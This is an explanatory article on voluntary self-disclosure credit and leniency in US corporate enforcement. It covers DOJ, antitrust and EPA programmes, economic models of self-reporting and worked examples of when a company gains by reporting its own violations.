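# Voluntary self-disclosure credit and leniency in corporate enforcement

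## What is credit for self-disclosure?

Credit for self-disclosure is a reduction in punishment that an enforcement agency offers a company for reporting its own violation of the law. US prosecutors offer it, and so do the agencies that police securities markets, pollution and aviation. In return, the agency learns of a violation it might never have found and usually gets the company's help in identifying the people responsible. Lawyers call the report a voluntary self-disclosure if the company makes it before the agency knows of the violation and without a legal duty to report. Leniency is the reduced penalty, or the absence of any penalty, that the agency promises for such a report.

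Suppose a manufacturer's auditors find that its sales staff abroad have been paying government officials to win contracts. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), a 1977 US law, makes such payments a crime. No prosecutor knows about the payments. The company will stop them and discipline the staff in any case, but it still has to decide whether to tell the Justice Department about them.

Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *The Disclosure Calculus*, a practitioners' article from the law firm White & Case, describe what a company weighs when deciding whether to report a violation. If it reports promptly, it may escape prosecution, but it takes on legal fees, disruption and an investigation of unknown length and scope. The outcome will probably become public and may prompt lawsuits. If it stays quiet, the government may never find out, and a company that cooperates well after discovery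 can still earn a smaller reduction in its penalty. The decision depends heavily on the detection probability, meaning the chance that an enforcer learns of a violation the company does not report. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, explain that a company indifferent to risk values a possible fine at its amount multiplied by that chance. Disclosure can also bring collateral costs, meaning lawsuits, lost customers, delays and other investigations, and the enforcer offering leniency controls few of them.

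### Why the company answers for its staff

The manufacturer faces this choice only because US law treats the salesmen's crime as the company's own. Courts carried this doctrine, called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), over from civil lawsuits into criminal law. According to the *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the Department of Justice's standing guidance to prosecutors, the government must show that the employee acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

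The test is easy to meet because the employee need only have acted partly for the company's benefit. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Automated Medical Laboratories, which had argued that the employee at fault was serving his own ambition. The court held that he had acted partly for the company's benefit because his advancement depended on its doing well. The company need not have profited from the crime, and a written policy forbidding the conduct is no defence. According to *Corporations, Directors, And Officers*, the employee's rank usually doesn't matter in federal cases, although some states hold a corporation criminally liable only for the acts of directors or senior managers.

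The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). For most of 1904, the railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to refund 5 cents of that to keep a Detroit dealer from switching to water shipping. The federal Elkins Act of 1903 banned such rebates and attributed an agent's acts to the carrier. After a jury convicted on six counts, the trial court fined the railroad $108,000 and its assistant traffic manager $6,000.

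The railroad objected that the fine fell on innocent stockholders, and that neither they nor the board had authorized a crime. The justices rejected this argument, noting that the government had been unable to enforce the ban on rebates effectively while it could punish only individuals, because the corporations collected the benefit. Corporations also carried on nearly all interstate commerce, so immunity for them would have removed the main means of controlling it.

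A rule this broad covers many companies whose managers did nothing wrong, so prosecutors must decide which of them deserve to be charged. Under the Department of Justice's guidance, they weigh eleven factors, including the seriousness of the offence, how far up the company it reached, and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily and in time. If a company has a sound compliance programme, they may decline to charge it for a rogue employee's isolated act. Leniency is a promise about how prosecutors will use that discretion. The guidance creates no rights that companies can enforce in court, so how far they can rely on the promise depends largely on the department's record of keeping it.

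### What the company pays, and how a case ends

A fine is a punishment whose size depends on the offence and the company's conduct. Disgorgement requires the company to pay the state the profit it made from a violation, in addition to any fine. If, hypothetically, the manufacturer made $10 million in profit from the bribes and faced a $15 million fine, the full penalty would be $25 million. Leniency that cancelled the fine but kept the disgorgement would still cost the company $10 million, plus legal and investigation expenses.

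The best result available to the manufacturer is a declination, a prosecutor's formal decision not to charge a company, usually on condition that it gives up its illegal gains. Prosecutors often drop weak cases without announcing it, but the Justice Department publishes declinations made under a self-disclosure policy, and the company may well have committed a crime that prosecutors could prove. In June 2016, as Andrews and colleagues recount, the department closed its bribery inquiry into the internet company Akamai Technologies with a declination. In its letter to the company, the department cited Akamai's prompt disclosure, cooperation and repairs to its own controls, and noted that Akamai would surrender its gains to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

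A non-prosecution agreement, which is less generous than a declination, is a contract in which prosecutors file no charges while the company pays and meets set conditions for a fixed term, typically three years. If the company breaks the terms, they can still prosecute. General Cable, a maker of wire and cable, signed one in December 2016 and paid a $20 million penalty. It had reported its own foreign bribery, cooperated fully and reformed its controls, but prosecutors refused a declination because senior executives had knowingly failed to control payments that went on for ten years and earned the company more than $50 million. They did cut the fine to half the minimum under the US Sentencing Guidelines, the federal rules for calculating punishment.

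The Department of Justice defends such agreements as a middle course between declining to prosecute and seeking a conviction. It defends the similar deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file a charge and then suspend it, on the same ground. Declining to prosecute may let a corporate criminal escape without consequences. A conviction can hurt employees, pensioners and investors who had no part in the crime, and it can shut a company out of government contracts.

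None of these outcomes normally protects the people who committed the offence. Outside antitrust cases, the department's prosecutors should not agree to protect individuals in a settlement with their company except in extraordinary circumstances. A manager who took part in the bribery therefore has a personal reason to argue against reporting it, even when the company would gain by doing so.

### Three designs

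Most of the programmes that reward self-reporting follow one of three designs, and evidence about one does not transfer easily to another.

Single-firm credit, the kind available to the bribing manufacturer, gives a company a lighter penalty for reporting its own violation, whatever other companies do. The company may have to report before a whistleblower or a journalist does, but it doesn't lose the benefit if a rival reports first. The Justice Department's general corporate policy works this way, as do the separate programmes of the SEC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

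Cartel immunity depends on that rivalry. A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, and each member holds evidence that could convict the rest. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division promises not to prosecute the first member to confess, but makes no such promise to the others. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008), which it updated in 2017 and has since replaced, reported that second applicants had on several occasions missed immunity by a matter of hours. A member that distrusts the others may therefore have good reason to confess even if it thinks the government will never find the cartel unaided. The manufacturer with the bribery problem has no co-conspirators of that kind who might confess first.

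Penalty-free safety reporting, by contrast, aims to identify hazards before they kill anyone. The best-known examples are in aviation. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude, then notices and corrects the error. This is a close call, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The regulator would rather learn about many close calls than punish the few it detects. Such schemes rely on use protection, a rule limiting how an enforcer may use a report against the person or company that made it.

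Enforcement programs and safety reporting schemes need to treat names in opposite ways because their purposes differ. To earn any cooperation credit from the Justice Department, a company must make a good-faith effort to identify every individual involved in the misconduct. A safety scheme that collected names in order to punish people would soon stop receiving reports. Safety reports can also describe events in which nobody broke a law, whereas an applicant for cartel immunity must admit to a crime. An AI developer that discovers its model has a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled, may likewise have something important to report without having broken any law.

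### Duties to report, and cooperation after the fact

All three designs reward a company or a person for reporting, whereas mandatory reporting penalizes them for failing to report an event when the law requires it. US law, for instance, requires the person in charge of a ship or an industrial plant to notify the federal government immediately of an oil spill or a large release of a hazardous chemical, and makes failure to do so a crime. Such a duty does not remove the problem of detection, because an operator who thinks nobody will notice the spill may also think nobody will notice the missing report.

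The two approaches conflict when a company reports something it already had to report. In its general guidance, the Department of Justice counts a disclosure as voluntary only if the company had no existing obligation to make it, whether under a regulation, a contract or an earlier settlement. Under the definition in the department's 2026 policy, as quoted by the National Law Review, the company must have had no existing obligation to disclose the misconduct "to the Department". Read literally, the newer wording would let a company that must report to another regulator earn credit by also reporting to prosecutors, which is a large difference for a heavily regulated industry.

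Cooperation is separate from disclosure. It means helping an investigation by handing over documents, making employees available for interviews and explaining who did what. A company can do all of this after receiving a subpoena, or it can report itself and then be slow to help, so prosecutors assess disclosure and cooperation independently. The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer, which settled a bribery case two months before General Cable did, had cooperated fully but had not come forward voluntarily. It received 20 percent off the lowest guideline fine, while General Cable received 50 percent. The gap also reflects Embraer's failure to complete its internal reforms.

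Cooperation mostly makes a known case easier to prove, while disclosure can reveal a case the government did not know about. If an agency rewards both about equally, a company has little reason to report misconduct before the government discovers it.

### From antitrust to the whole department

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division began the first of these programmes in 1978, rewrote it substantially in 1993 and added a version for individuals a year later. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing rules, issued guidelines for organizations under which self-reporting counts in calculating a fine. The EPA followed in 1995 with an audit policy that reduces civil penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Companies that reported foreign bribery had no formal assurance of better treatment until April 2016, when the Justice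 Department's Criminal Division launched a pilot programme for cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The division made the pilot permanent in 2017 and extended its approach to all its corporate cases in 2023. In May 2025 it replaced a presumption that it would decline to prosecute companies that meet its conditions with a commitment to do so. On March 10, 2026 the Justice Department announced its first department-wide policy for corporate criminal cases, which covers all of them except antitrust cases.

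### What a leniency policy has to settle

Each of these agencies had to decide who may report, by when, to whom, and for what benefit. A program can be open to any company or to only one member of a conspiracy. The Antitrust Division's 2017 guide also excluded companies that had coerced others into a cartel, since a ringleader could otherwise organize the crime and then receive immunity.

The May 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* required companies to report misconduct "within a reasonably prompt time" and to prove that they had done so. A vague deadline allows for complicated investigations, but a company can report misconduct and learn afterwards that it was late. This happened to the chemical company Albemarle, which, as Andrews and colleagues note, reported about nine months after it obtained evidence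 of misconduct.

A company can also lose credit by disclosing to the wrong agency. Under the 2026 policy, a company that tells only a civil regulator or a state government has generally not made a voluntary self-disclosure, though prosecutors may make an exception if it acted in good faith. An agency can promise leniency only in its own enforcement decisions. A leniency letter under the 2017 antitrust guide bound only the Antitrust Division, so every other federal and state prosecutor could still bring a case.

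## When does it pay a company to report itself?

A company that has found its own violation can compare the certain cost of reporting it with the average cost of staying silent. Economists calculate the cost of silence with an idea from Gary Becker, whose 1968 article began the modern economics of law enforcement. Becker's offender weighs the gain from an offence against an expected penalty, which is the detection probability p multiplied by the sanction S. A $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance both have an expected value of $1,000.

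Polinsky and Shavell use these figures to explain why a state would prefer the larger fine. Both fines equally deter a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome. But inspectors cost money, while raising a fine costs next to nothing. A state that follows this reasoning catches few violators and punishes them heavily. Its violators face a $10,000 penalty if caught, but an offence costs them only $1,000 on average, and this gap gives the state room to offer leniency.

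### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how an enforcer can obtain reports while barely weakening deterrence. In its simplest model, each person decides whether to commit a harmful act, and people differ in how much they gain from it. Inspectors examine a random share p of the population and always find out whether a person they examine committed the act. Anyone they catch pays a fine of S. People therefore commit the act only if they gain at least pS from it.

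Suppose violators can confess and pay a fixed sum r, after which inspectors leave them alone. Those who stay silent still face a probability p of paying S. Confessing costs no more than silence, on average, if r is at most pS, so the state sets r at pS, or slightly less so that confessing is strictly cheaper. Every violator then confesses. Because a violation still costs about pS, almost exactly the same people commit one as before.

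In Polinsky and Shavell's illustration, the fine is $1,000 and the probability of detection is 10 percent, so the expected fine is $100. If the state fines offenders $95 or $99 when they report themselves, they will do so, and the offence becomes only slightly more attractive.

Self-reporting saves the state money on inspections. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms are breaking a rule and each inspection costs $500. Without self-reporting, inspectors visit 100 firms at a cost of $50,000 and catch about 20 violators, who pay a total of $20,000 in fines. If violators can confess and pay $99 instead, all 200 do, and inspectors need to visit only a tenth of the remaining 800 firms, at a cost of $40,000. The state collects $19,800, which is $200 less than before, but spends $10,000 less on inspections.

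Violators who report also bear less risk, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one. A risk-averse violator would pay more than $100 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000, so the state could charge more than $100 and still get the report. Harford (1987), writing about pollution reports before Kaplow and Shavell, assumed that firms are risk-neutral, partly because investors can spread this kind of risk across many holdings. The reduction in risk may therefore be worth little to a large listed company.

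The inspectors must keep visiting silent firms at the old rate, because those inspections are why the 200 confessed. If the agency cuts them, pS falls, and so does the amount it can charge for a confession. A budget office might well ask why the agency still pays for 80 inspections, since in the example they would find no violators.

An agency might still choose a different inspection rate once violators can report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell found that the best rate could be higher or lower than before. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) extended the analysis to markets with a few large firms. If inspections cost the same for firms of any size, a regulator pursuing the public interest would accept less compliance with self-reporting than without it in a concentrated market, and would seek more in a competitive one. The pattern reverses if inspection costs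 rise with firm size. So an enforcer can keep deterrence the same under self-reporting, but may have good reasons not to.

Companies can also confess to only part of what they did. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a fuller model, where violations differ in seriousness and the enforcer still examines some of those who confess. Suppose the maximum sanction is $100 million, and that a company pays $40 million if it admits the worst violation and $20 million if it admits a minor one. Their formula implies that the enforcer should examine 40 percent of the companies that admit nothing, 25 percent of those that admit the minor violation, and none of those that admit the worst. A company that hides the worst violation behind a minor confession then pays $20 million and runs a 25 percent risk of paying another $80 million. On average it pays $40 million, the same as if it had admitted the worst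 violation.

### When the saving shrinks

The basic result depends on the assumptions that violators know p and S, that examinations are accurate, and that the enforcer can collect fines at no cost. It also requires that the person who committed the act decides whether to report it, and that a confession costs that person only r.

Inspectors' mistakes do little to weaken the argument. If an examination misses one guilty firm in five, the expected fine in the $1,000 example falls from $100 to $80, and the enforcer has to lower the fine for confessing to match. Kaplow and Shavell found that such errors make self-reporting relatively more valuable. An enforcer with unreliable examinations must conduct more of them to deter violations, so it saves more when violators come forward.

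Collection costs can reverse the result. When every violator confesses, the state has to process a payment from each of them, including those it would never have caught. Suppose an inspection costs $500 and the state inspects 10 percent of violators. Each confession then saves $50 on average. If processing a payment costs $20, the extra payments cost $18 per violator, and the state comes out $32 ahead. If processing costs $60, the state loses $4 per violator. This is one reason no country asks drivers to report their own illegal left turns. Another is that confessions wouldn't save the expense of an officer at the junction, who would still be needed to watch other drivers.

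Working independently of Kaplow and Shavell, the economist Arun Malik examined this trade-off for pollution in 1993. In his model, factories emit pollution partly by chance, the regulator measures it imprecisely, and audits and penalties both cost money. According to Heyes's survey of the field, *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000), Malik found that a regulator needs to audit firms less often when they must report themselves but has to punish them more often. Whether society gains depends on the relative cost of audits and penalties, the accuracy of monitoring, and how much effort at pollution control the regulator wants.

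The right discount also depends on how much the enforcer already knows. Kaplow and Shavell considered police who know that a crime has occurred and are looking for the culprit, so a confession ends the search. The reduction needed to obtain a confession is S(1 − p), where S is the sanction and p is the chance of being caught without confessing. It is large when the police have little evidence and small once they have nearly solved the case. This gives an economic reason for the usual rule that a company must come forward before the enforcer knows of the violation.

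### Earlier repairs and less concealment

When harm continues until somebody stops it, as when a chemical plant's tank leaks into groundwater, early notice may matter more than any saving on inspectors. In the model in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes 1999), firms that report always clean up as far as the benefits justify, while silent firms clean up only if the enforcer catches them. With a 10 percent chance of detection, nine in ten hidden leaks would keep spreading. Innes also found that the state can raise the penalty for silence at no cost, since firms that report never pay it, and so achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement effort.

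The size of this benefit varies with the offence. The manufacturer that discovered bribes and would stop paying them anyway has less left to remedy than the owner of a leaking tank.

A heavy fine for the original violation can delay repairs. Heyes gives the example of an oil tanker's captain who has spilled oil and hopes nobody will trace it to the ship. A larger fine for spilling gives the captain more reason to say nothing, which delays the clean-up. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, applied similar reasoning to factories that must report their own compliance. In their model, as Heyes describes it, a firm's pollution-control machine sometimes stops working, and a firm that reports this has to restart it. A high fine for non-compliance leads firms to conceal the stoppage and leave the machine off. Under plausible conditions, a lower fine for non-compliance produces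 more compliance.

*Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) models firms that are sure to pay a fine for excess pollution they report, and risk an additional penalty if the regulator discovers that they reported too little. Raising the fine for excess pollution makes them pollute less, but it probably also widens the gap between what they emit and what they report. To get honest reports, a regulator needs to make the penalty for a concealed violation much larger than the penalty for an admitted one.

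Concealment costs money too. Heyes describes firms that build clean but useless sections of a plant for inspectors to sample. Others could buy surrounding land, because US inspectors must make at least their first checks from outside the fence and their instruments may work less well at a distance. In *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, Innes (2001) argued that self-reporting has a further advantage because firms that report don't spend money on avoiding detection, and the government can sometimes deter violations with less effort as a result. A firm saves this money only if, before spending it, it expects to report. A firm that has already spent years disguising bribes as consulting fees can't recover the expense by confessing later.

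### The costs that a waiver leaves in place

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, an enforcer can always obtain a report by making r low enough, provided there is some chance of detection. But even if prosecutors waive the whole fine, a real company usually has to pay disgorgement, D, and the legal and staff costs of cooperation, C, and it bears the collateral costs, L.

A company that reports and receives a full waiver therefore pays D + C + L for certain. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the enforcer finds out, in which case it pays S + D + L. Reporting is worthwhile when

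D + C + L ≤ p(S + D + L).

Suppose the manufacturer faces a fine of $100 million, disgorgement of $30 million, cooperation costs of $10 million and collateral costs of $20 million. Reporting costs it $60 million, while staying silent costs it $150 million if the enforcer finds out. The company should therefore report if it puts the probability of detection at 40 percent (60 divided by 150) or more. At 50 percent, silence costs $75 million on average, so reporting saves $15 million. At 20 percent, silence costs $30 million on average, half the cost of reporting.

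The threshold depends on the costs, not on the probability of detection, which only determines where the company stands relative to it. The following table shows, in millions of dollars, how a change in any of the costs moves the threshold.

| Case | Cost of reporting | Cost if the enforcer finds out | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 | 150 | 0.40 |
| Fine of 200 | 60 | 250 | 0.24 |
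| Fine of 50 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Collateral costs of 50 | 90 | 180 | 0.50 |
| Reporters escape collateral costs | 40 | 150 | 0.27 |
| Reporters keep their profit | 30 | 150 | 0.20 |
| Reporters pay half the fine | 110 | 150 | 0.73 |
| Silent companies get 20 percent off the fine if they cooperate once the enforcer finds out | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |

A bigger fine makes reporting more attractive because a company that reports doesn't pay it, so an agency with weak penalties has little to offer. If the fine is zero, a company that cares only about these costs never reports, however likely detection is. An AI developer would be in that position if its model had a dangerous capability but the developer had broken no law.

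Collateral costs discourage reporting because a company that reports is certain to bear them, while one that stays silent bears them only if the enforcer finds out. At the original threshold, a 0.4 probability of detection, an extra $10 million in lawsuits adds $10 million to the cost of reporting but only $4 million to the average cost of silence. An agency could help by keeping reports confidential or by persuading other agencies not to take action of their own. Sparing only the companies that report from collateral costs would lower the threshold to 0.27, compared with 0.31 if no company bore them.

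With a partial discount, reporting pays only if detection is much more likely. If the manufacturer received half off its fine, the reduction that General Cable got in 2016, it would have to put the chance of detection above 73 percent for reporting to pay. The final row covers a company that stays silent, cooperates only after discovery, and gets the 20 percent discount that Embraer received. That company also pays the $10 million in cooperation costs, so the discount on its fine raises the threshold for reporting only slightly, to 43 percent. A larger discount for late cooperation would raise it further.

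Doubt about the promise has a similar effect. Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that prosecutors will judge its report late, as happened to Albemarle, and charge half the fine. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of reporting and raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.47.

These calculations simplify the decision in at least two ways. Lawsuits may be larger when the news comes from prosecutors than when it comes from the company. If discovery doubled the collateral costs to $40 million, the threshold would fall to 0.35. The fine may also be smaller than the statute suggests, because a company can pay lawyers to contest it, so the calculation should use the penalty the company expects to pay, which may be well below the legal maximum.

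### What happens when detection is unlikely

At a detection probability of 20 percent, the manufacturer stays silent even though prosecutors are offering to forgive the entire $100 million fine, because reporting still costs the company $30 million more on average than silence. Prosecutors could close that difference by also forgiving the disgorgement, but the company would then keep the profits of its crime.

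The state could instead raise the fine for silent companies. Making the manufacturer indifferent would require a fine of $250 million at a detection probability of 20 percent, or $550 million at 10 percent. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the manufacturer's assets were worth only $90 million, discovery could cost it no more than that, and its threshold would rise to 0.67. Heyes cites Ringleb and Wiggins (1992), who argued that large US corporations put their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets for this reason.

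Regulators could also pay companies to report. Kaplow and Shavell noted that rewards for truthfulness might improve on their scheme, though enforcers did not offer them in practice. The business school ESMT Berlin describes a more recent model, by a researcher named Sun, in which a regulator pays firms a subsidy for disclosing environmental violations. The subsidy shrinks with each day since the last inspection, which gives firms a reason to report quickly. Payments could persuade companies to report when a waiver would not be enough. They could also tempt a company to commit violations to collect the subsidy, and a legislature may find it hard to defend paying polluters.

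Without such payments, an agency will hear mostly from companies it had a good chance of catching. Suppose four manufacturers with identical costs estimate their chances of detection at 10, 30, 60 and 80 percent. A full waiver brings in only the last two. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, concluded that when violators' risks differ, even the best possible scheme does not draw reports from all of them. The scheme can still do some good by drawing in the violators most likely to be caught, because a fine set for violators in general is too heavy for them. Trying to attract the rest would mean offering everyone a much lower penalty, including offenders whom the enforcer would probably have caught and fined in full.

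Some self-reports reveal misconduct that the enforcer would have found anyway. If a company correctly estimates its risk of being caught at 80 percent, the enforcer would have missed the misconduct without a report only one time in five. At a 10 percent risk, the enforcer would have missed it nine times in ten, but the company has less reason to report. An agency that counts every self-report as a discovery will therefore overstate how much misconduct leniency has uncovered.

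Some companies report even when the calculation favours silence. Heyes notes that statistical estimates of reporting usually predict some reports even with no enforcement. He suggests that honest managers, and employees or customers who won't tolerate dishonesty, may explain part of this. The calculation is better for predicting how companies respond to a policy change than whether a particular company will report itself.

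### Whose estimate of detection counts

Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on the probability of detection that offenders perceive rather than the true one. Agencies rarely publish the odds of detection, and people judge probabilities badly. A company that underestimates its risk may keep quiet when reporting would have saved it money. An agency that hires more investigators may see no change in reporting until companies notice.

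A company deciding whether to report itself needs to estimate its chance of being caught based on what it has found. Suppose prosecutors catch one bribery scheme in twenty. That average is of little use to a manufacturer once its lawyers have read the salesmen's emails. They may learn that only two people knew about the payments and both have retired, or that a bookkeeper resigned in protest and took copies of the invoices. The company could reasonably put its chance of being caught at 2 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second.

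Whistleblowers can account for most of the difference. Suppose prosecutors have a 10 percent chance of finding the bribes without help, and five employees know about them. If each employee independently has a 5 percent chance of telling the government, the overall detection probability is about 30 percent. If ten employees know, it is about 46 percent, which is above the manufacturer's threshold of 40 percent. A reward for informants can have the same effect even if no more employees know. If it raises each person's chance of reporting from 5 to 10 percent, the overall probability with five employees is about 47 percent.

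Colleagues often share loyalties and a fear of dismissal, so their decisions about whether to report misconduct aren't really independent. The risk that at least one of ten witnesses will report it may therefore be lower than if each decided alone. But an internal investigation spreads knowledge of the misconduct, because each employee interviewed learns what the lawyers are looking for. A company that foresees this may prefer not to investigate. In a cartel, the other members are potential informants too.

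The manufacturer should estimate the chance of detection over the whole period in which the government can still bring a case. With a 10 percent chance each year for five years, the total is 41 percent, just enough to justify a report. After two years without detection, only three remain and the chance has fallen to 27 percent. A company that delays therefore has less and less reason to report, unless something new happens. If an employee threatens to go to the SEC, the estimate may jump back above 40 percent, and the company then has to report before prosecutors learn of the employee's allegations.

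## Can leniency weaken deterrence or discourage companies from looking?

Kaplow and Shavell argue that leniency barely weakens deterrence, but they assume that a company that confesses pays about as much as it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. Agencies offer the same discount to companies whose risks of detection differ widely. The discount is too small to make confessing worthwhile for companies that are unlikely to be caught, and much larger than needed to persuade those that are likely to be caught.

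### When a waiver makes the offence cheaper

The manufacturer in the earlier example faces a $100 million fine, disgorgement of its $30 million profit and $20 million in collateral costs, plus $10 million in cooperation costs if it reports. If the detection probability is 80 percent, paying bribes and staying silent costs it $120 million on average, which leaves it $90 million worse off than if it had obeyed the law. If prosecutors waive the fine for companies that report, paying bribes and confessing costs it $60 million, half as much as staying silent did, and leaves it only $30 million worse off.

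Bribery still loses money here because the company has to hand over what it earned. Without disgorgement, the manufacturer would break even, and a company with the same costs whose bribes earned $80 million would come out $50 million ahead. With disgorgement, both lose $30 million, however much the bribes earned. A programme that waives the whole fine should therefore still take the profit. *Battle for our Souls* (2023), a law review article, argues that corporate liability has to eliminate a company's expected profit from misconduct and also induce the company to detect and report it.

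Disgorgement is only a minimum, because misconduct can do more harm than the company gains from it. A factory that saves $1 million by dumping waste may do $20 million of damage, and if it gives up only the $1 million, its neighbours bear the loss. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, argue that a company should expect to pay for the full harm its staff do, even if it polices them well. Otherwise its prices will be too low to reflect that harm, and it will produce too much.

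A company may also stay silent until it expects to be caught. Suppose the detection probability is 40 percent, at which the manufacturer loses $30 million on average whether it confesses at once or never does, and that it always gets some warning before it is caught, such as an employee's threat to go to the authorities. If it can wait for the warning and still have its fine waived, it has a 60 percent chance of keeping its $30 million profit and a 40 percent chance of confessing and losing $30 million, so it gains $6 million on average from the crime. A strict reporting deadline that runs from the day the company learns of the misconduct removes this option.

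Some evidence suggests that overly generous terms do harm. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when many states were passing laws to encourage companies to audit their own pollution. Laws that kept audit findings confidential or gave limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, but more sweeping immunity raised it. Guerrero and Innes attribute the increase to companies having less reason to prevent pollution.

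### Why a company might stop looking

Companies are often better placed than the government to catch wrongdoing by their own staff. A brokerage firm, for example, can record its brokers' phone calls and check them for lies to customers. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, explained how the law can discourage such monitoring under strict liability, the rule that a company must answer for its employees' offences however hard it tried to prevent them.

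Recording brokers' calls reduces a firm's liability by deterring some of them from fraud, but it also increases that liability by preserving evidence of the frauds that happen anyway. Prosecutors can subpoena the tapes, and a company, unlike a person, has no constitutional right against self-incrimination. Arlen and Kraakman cite the securities firm Princeton Newport, whose own trading records and taped calls gave the government evidence of alleged wrongdoing.

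In their numerical example, five employees commit an offence if the firm does not monitor them, and the government detects each offence with a probability of one in five. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the probability of detection rises to one in two. If the fine is $10 million per offence, the firm can expect to pay for one offence, or $10 million, without monitoring. With monitoring, it can expect to pay for one and a half, or $15 million, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine to $100 million discourages monitoring further, because the difference in expected fines grows from $5 million to $50 million.

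Monitoring looks better if it deters more people. In a second version of the example, it reduces the number of offences from five to two and raises the detection probability only to one in three. Suppose each offence does $1 million of harm and the fine is $3 million, so the average penalty per offence equals the harm. Monitoring then prevents $3 million of harm but saves the firm only $1 million, so the firm would turn down a system that cost $2 million. A fine of $9 million would correct this, but each offence would then cost the firm an average of three times the harm. The firm would overspend on other precautions and give up worthwhile business.

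The firm might be tempted to announce that it is monitoring calls without doing so. In the first example, if employees believed the announcement, only three would offend, the detection probability would stay at one in five, and the firm would expect to pay $6 million. But employees who can't tell whether anyone listens to the tapes have good reason to suspect that nobody does, so the announcement may not deter anyone. The firm has even less incentive to investigate after an offence, since an investigation can't deter something that has already happened. Investigating may help the firm by stopping further offences, but otherwise it only adds to the risk of a fine.

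Leniency can improve these incentives. If the firm in the first example could halve its fine by reporting what it found, it would expect to pay $7.5 million with monitoring and $10 million without, so it would monitor as long as doing so cost less than $2.5 million.

A company that prefers not to know about its violations may not look for them, even if reporting is rewarded. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, examine the complaint that firms audit their own pollution too little because they fear regulators will use the findings against them. They propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated.

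A waiver alone might not be enough to make the manufacturer investigate. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a sales office is paying bribes, and an investigation would cost $1 million. If it does nothing, the government has a 20 percent chance of discovering any bribes, which would cost the company $150 million. Doing nothing therefore costs $7.5 million on average. An investigation would alert more employees and raise the chance of detection to, say, 30 percent. If the company then found bribes, staying silent would cost it $45 million on average and reporting them would cost $60 million, so it would stay silent. Investigating therefore costs $12.25 million on average, including the $1 million fee. The company is better off not looking, even though prosecutors would waive the entire fine if it reported the bribes. An AI developer could reason the same way about testing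 its models.

This calculation leaves out the benefit of stopping the bribes. A company that expected the payments to continue for years, with the risk of detection growing each year, would have more reason to investigate.

### Separate penalties for separate failures

Arlen and Kraakman propose holding a company liable both for an employee's offence and for its own failure to police its staff. They would leave ordinary precautions to strict liability, because a company knows better than a court whether, for instance, its bonuses reward short-term profit too heavily. But they would make monitoring, investigating and reporting legal duties, and impose a much higher penalty on a company that neglected them.

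In the first monitoring example, suppose each offence does $6 million of harm. For each offence the government learns of, a firm that meets its duties pays that harm divided by the probability of detection with monitoring, or $12 million. A firm that neglects its duties pays the harm divided by the lower probability without monitoring, or $30 million. The first firm expects to pay $18 million in total for its employees' three offences, and the second expects to pay $30 million for five. The $12 million difference equals the harm that monitoring prevents, so a firm will monitor whenever monitoring costs less than the harm it prevents.

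The penalty for staying silent may have to be higher still. A firm that has found an offence compares the $12 million it would pay after reporting with the risk of paying more later. If the government had only a 25 percent chance of discovering the offence on its own, a $30 million penalty would cost the silent firm $7.5 million on average, so it would not report. The penalty would have to be at least $48 million for silence to cost as much as reporting.

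The same approach would solve the manufacturer's problem with three levels of fine. Prosecutors could waive the fine if the company investigated and reported, set it a little over $150 million if the company investigated and stayed silent, and set it a little over $270 million if the company never looked. At exactly $150 million and $270 million, the three choices would each cost the company $16 million on average, so higher fines would make investigating and reporting the cheapest. With only the first two levels, the company would still do best by not looking.

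In the simplest version of Arlen and Kraakman's scheme, a company gets the lower penalty only if it has met every duty. A company with a poor compliance programme that discovers bribery has therefore already lost the reduction and gains nothing by reporting. Arlen and Kraakman thought separate reductions for monitoring, investigating and reporting would probably work better. Arlen later added full cooperation with the authorities to the list, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*. She thought negotiated settlements were probably the most effective way to apply such a scheme, and noted that criminal law tends to bring ruinous collateral penalties.

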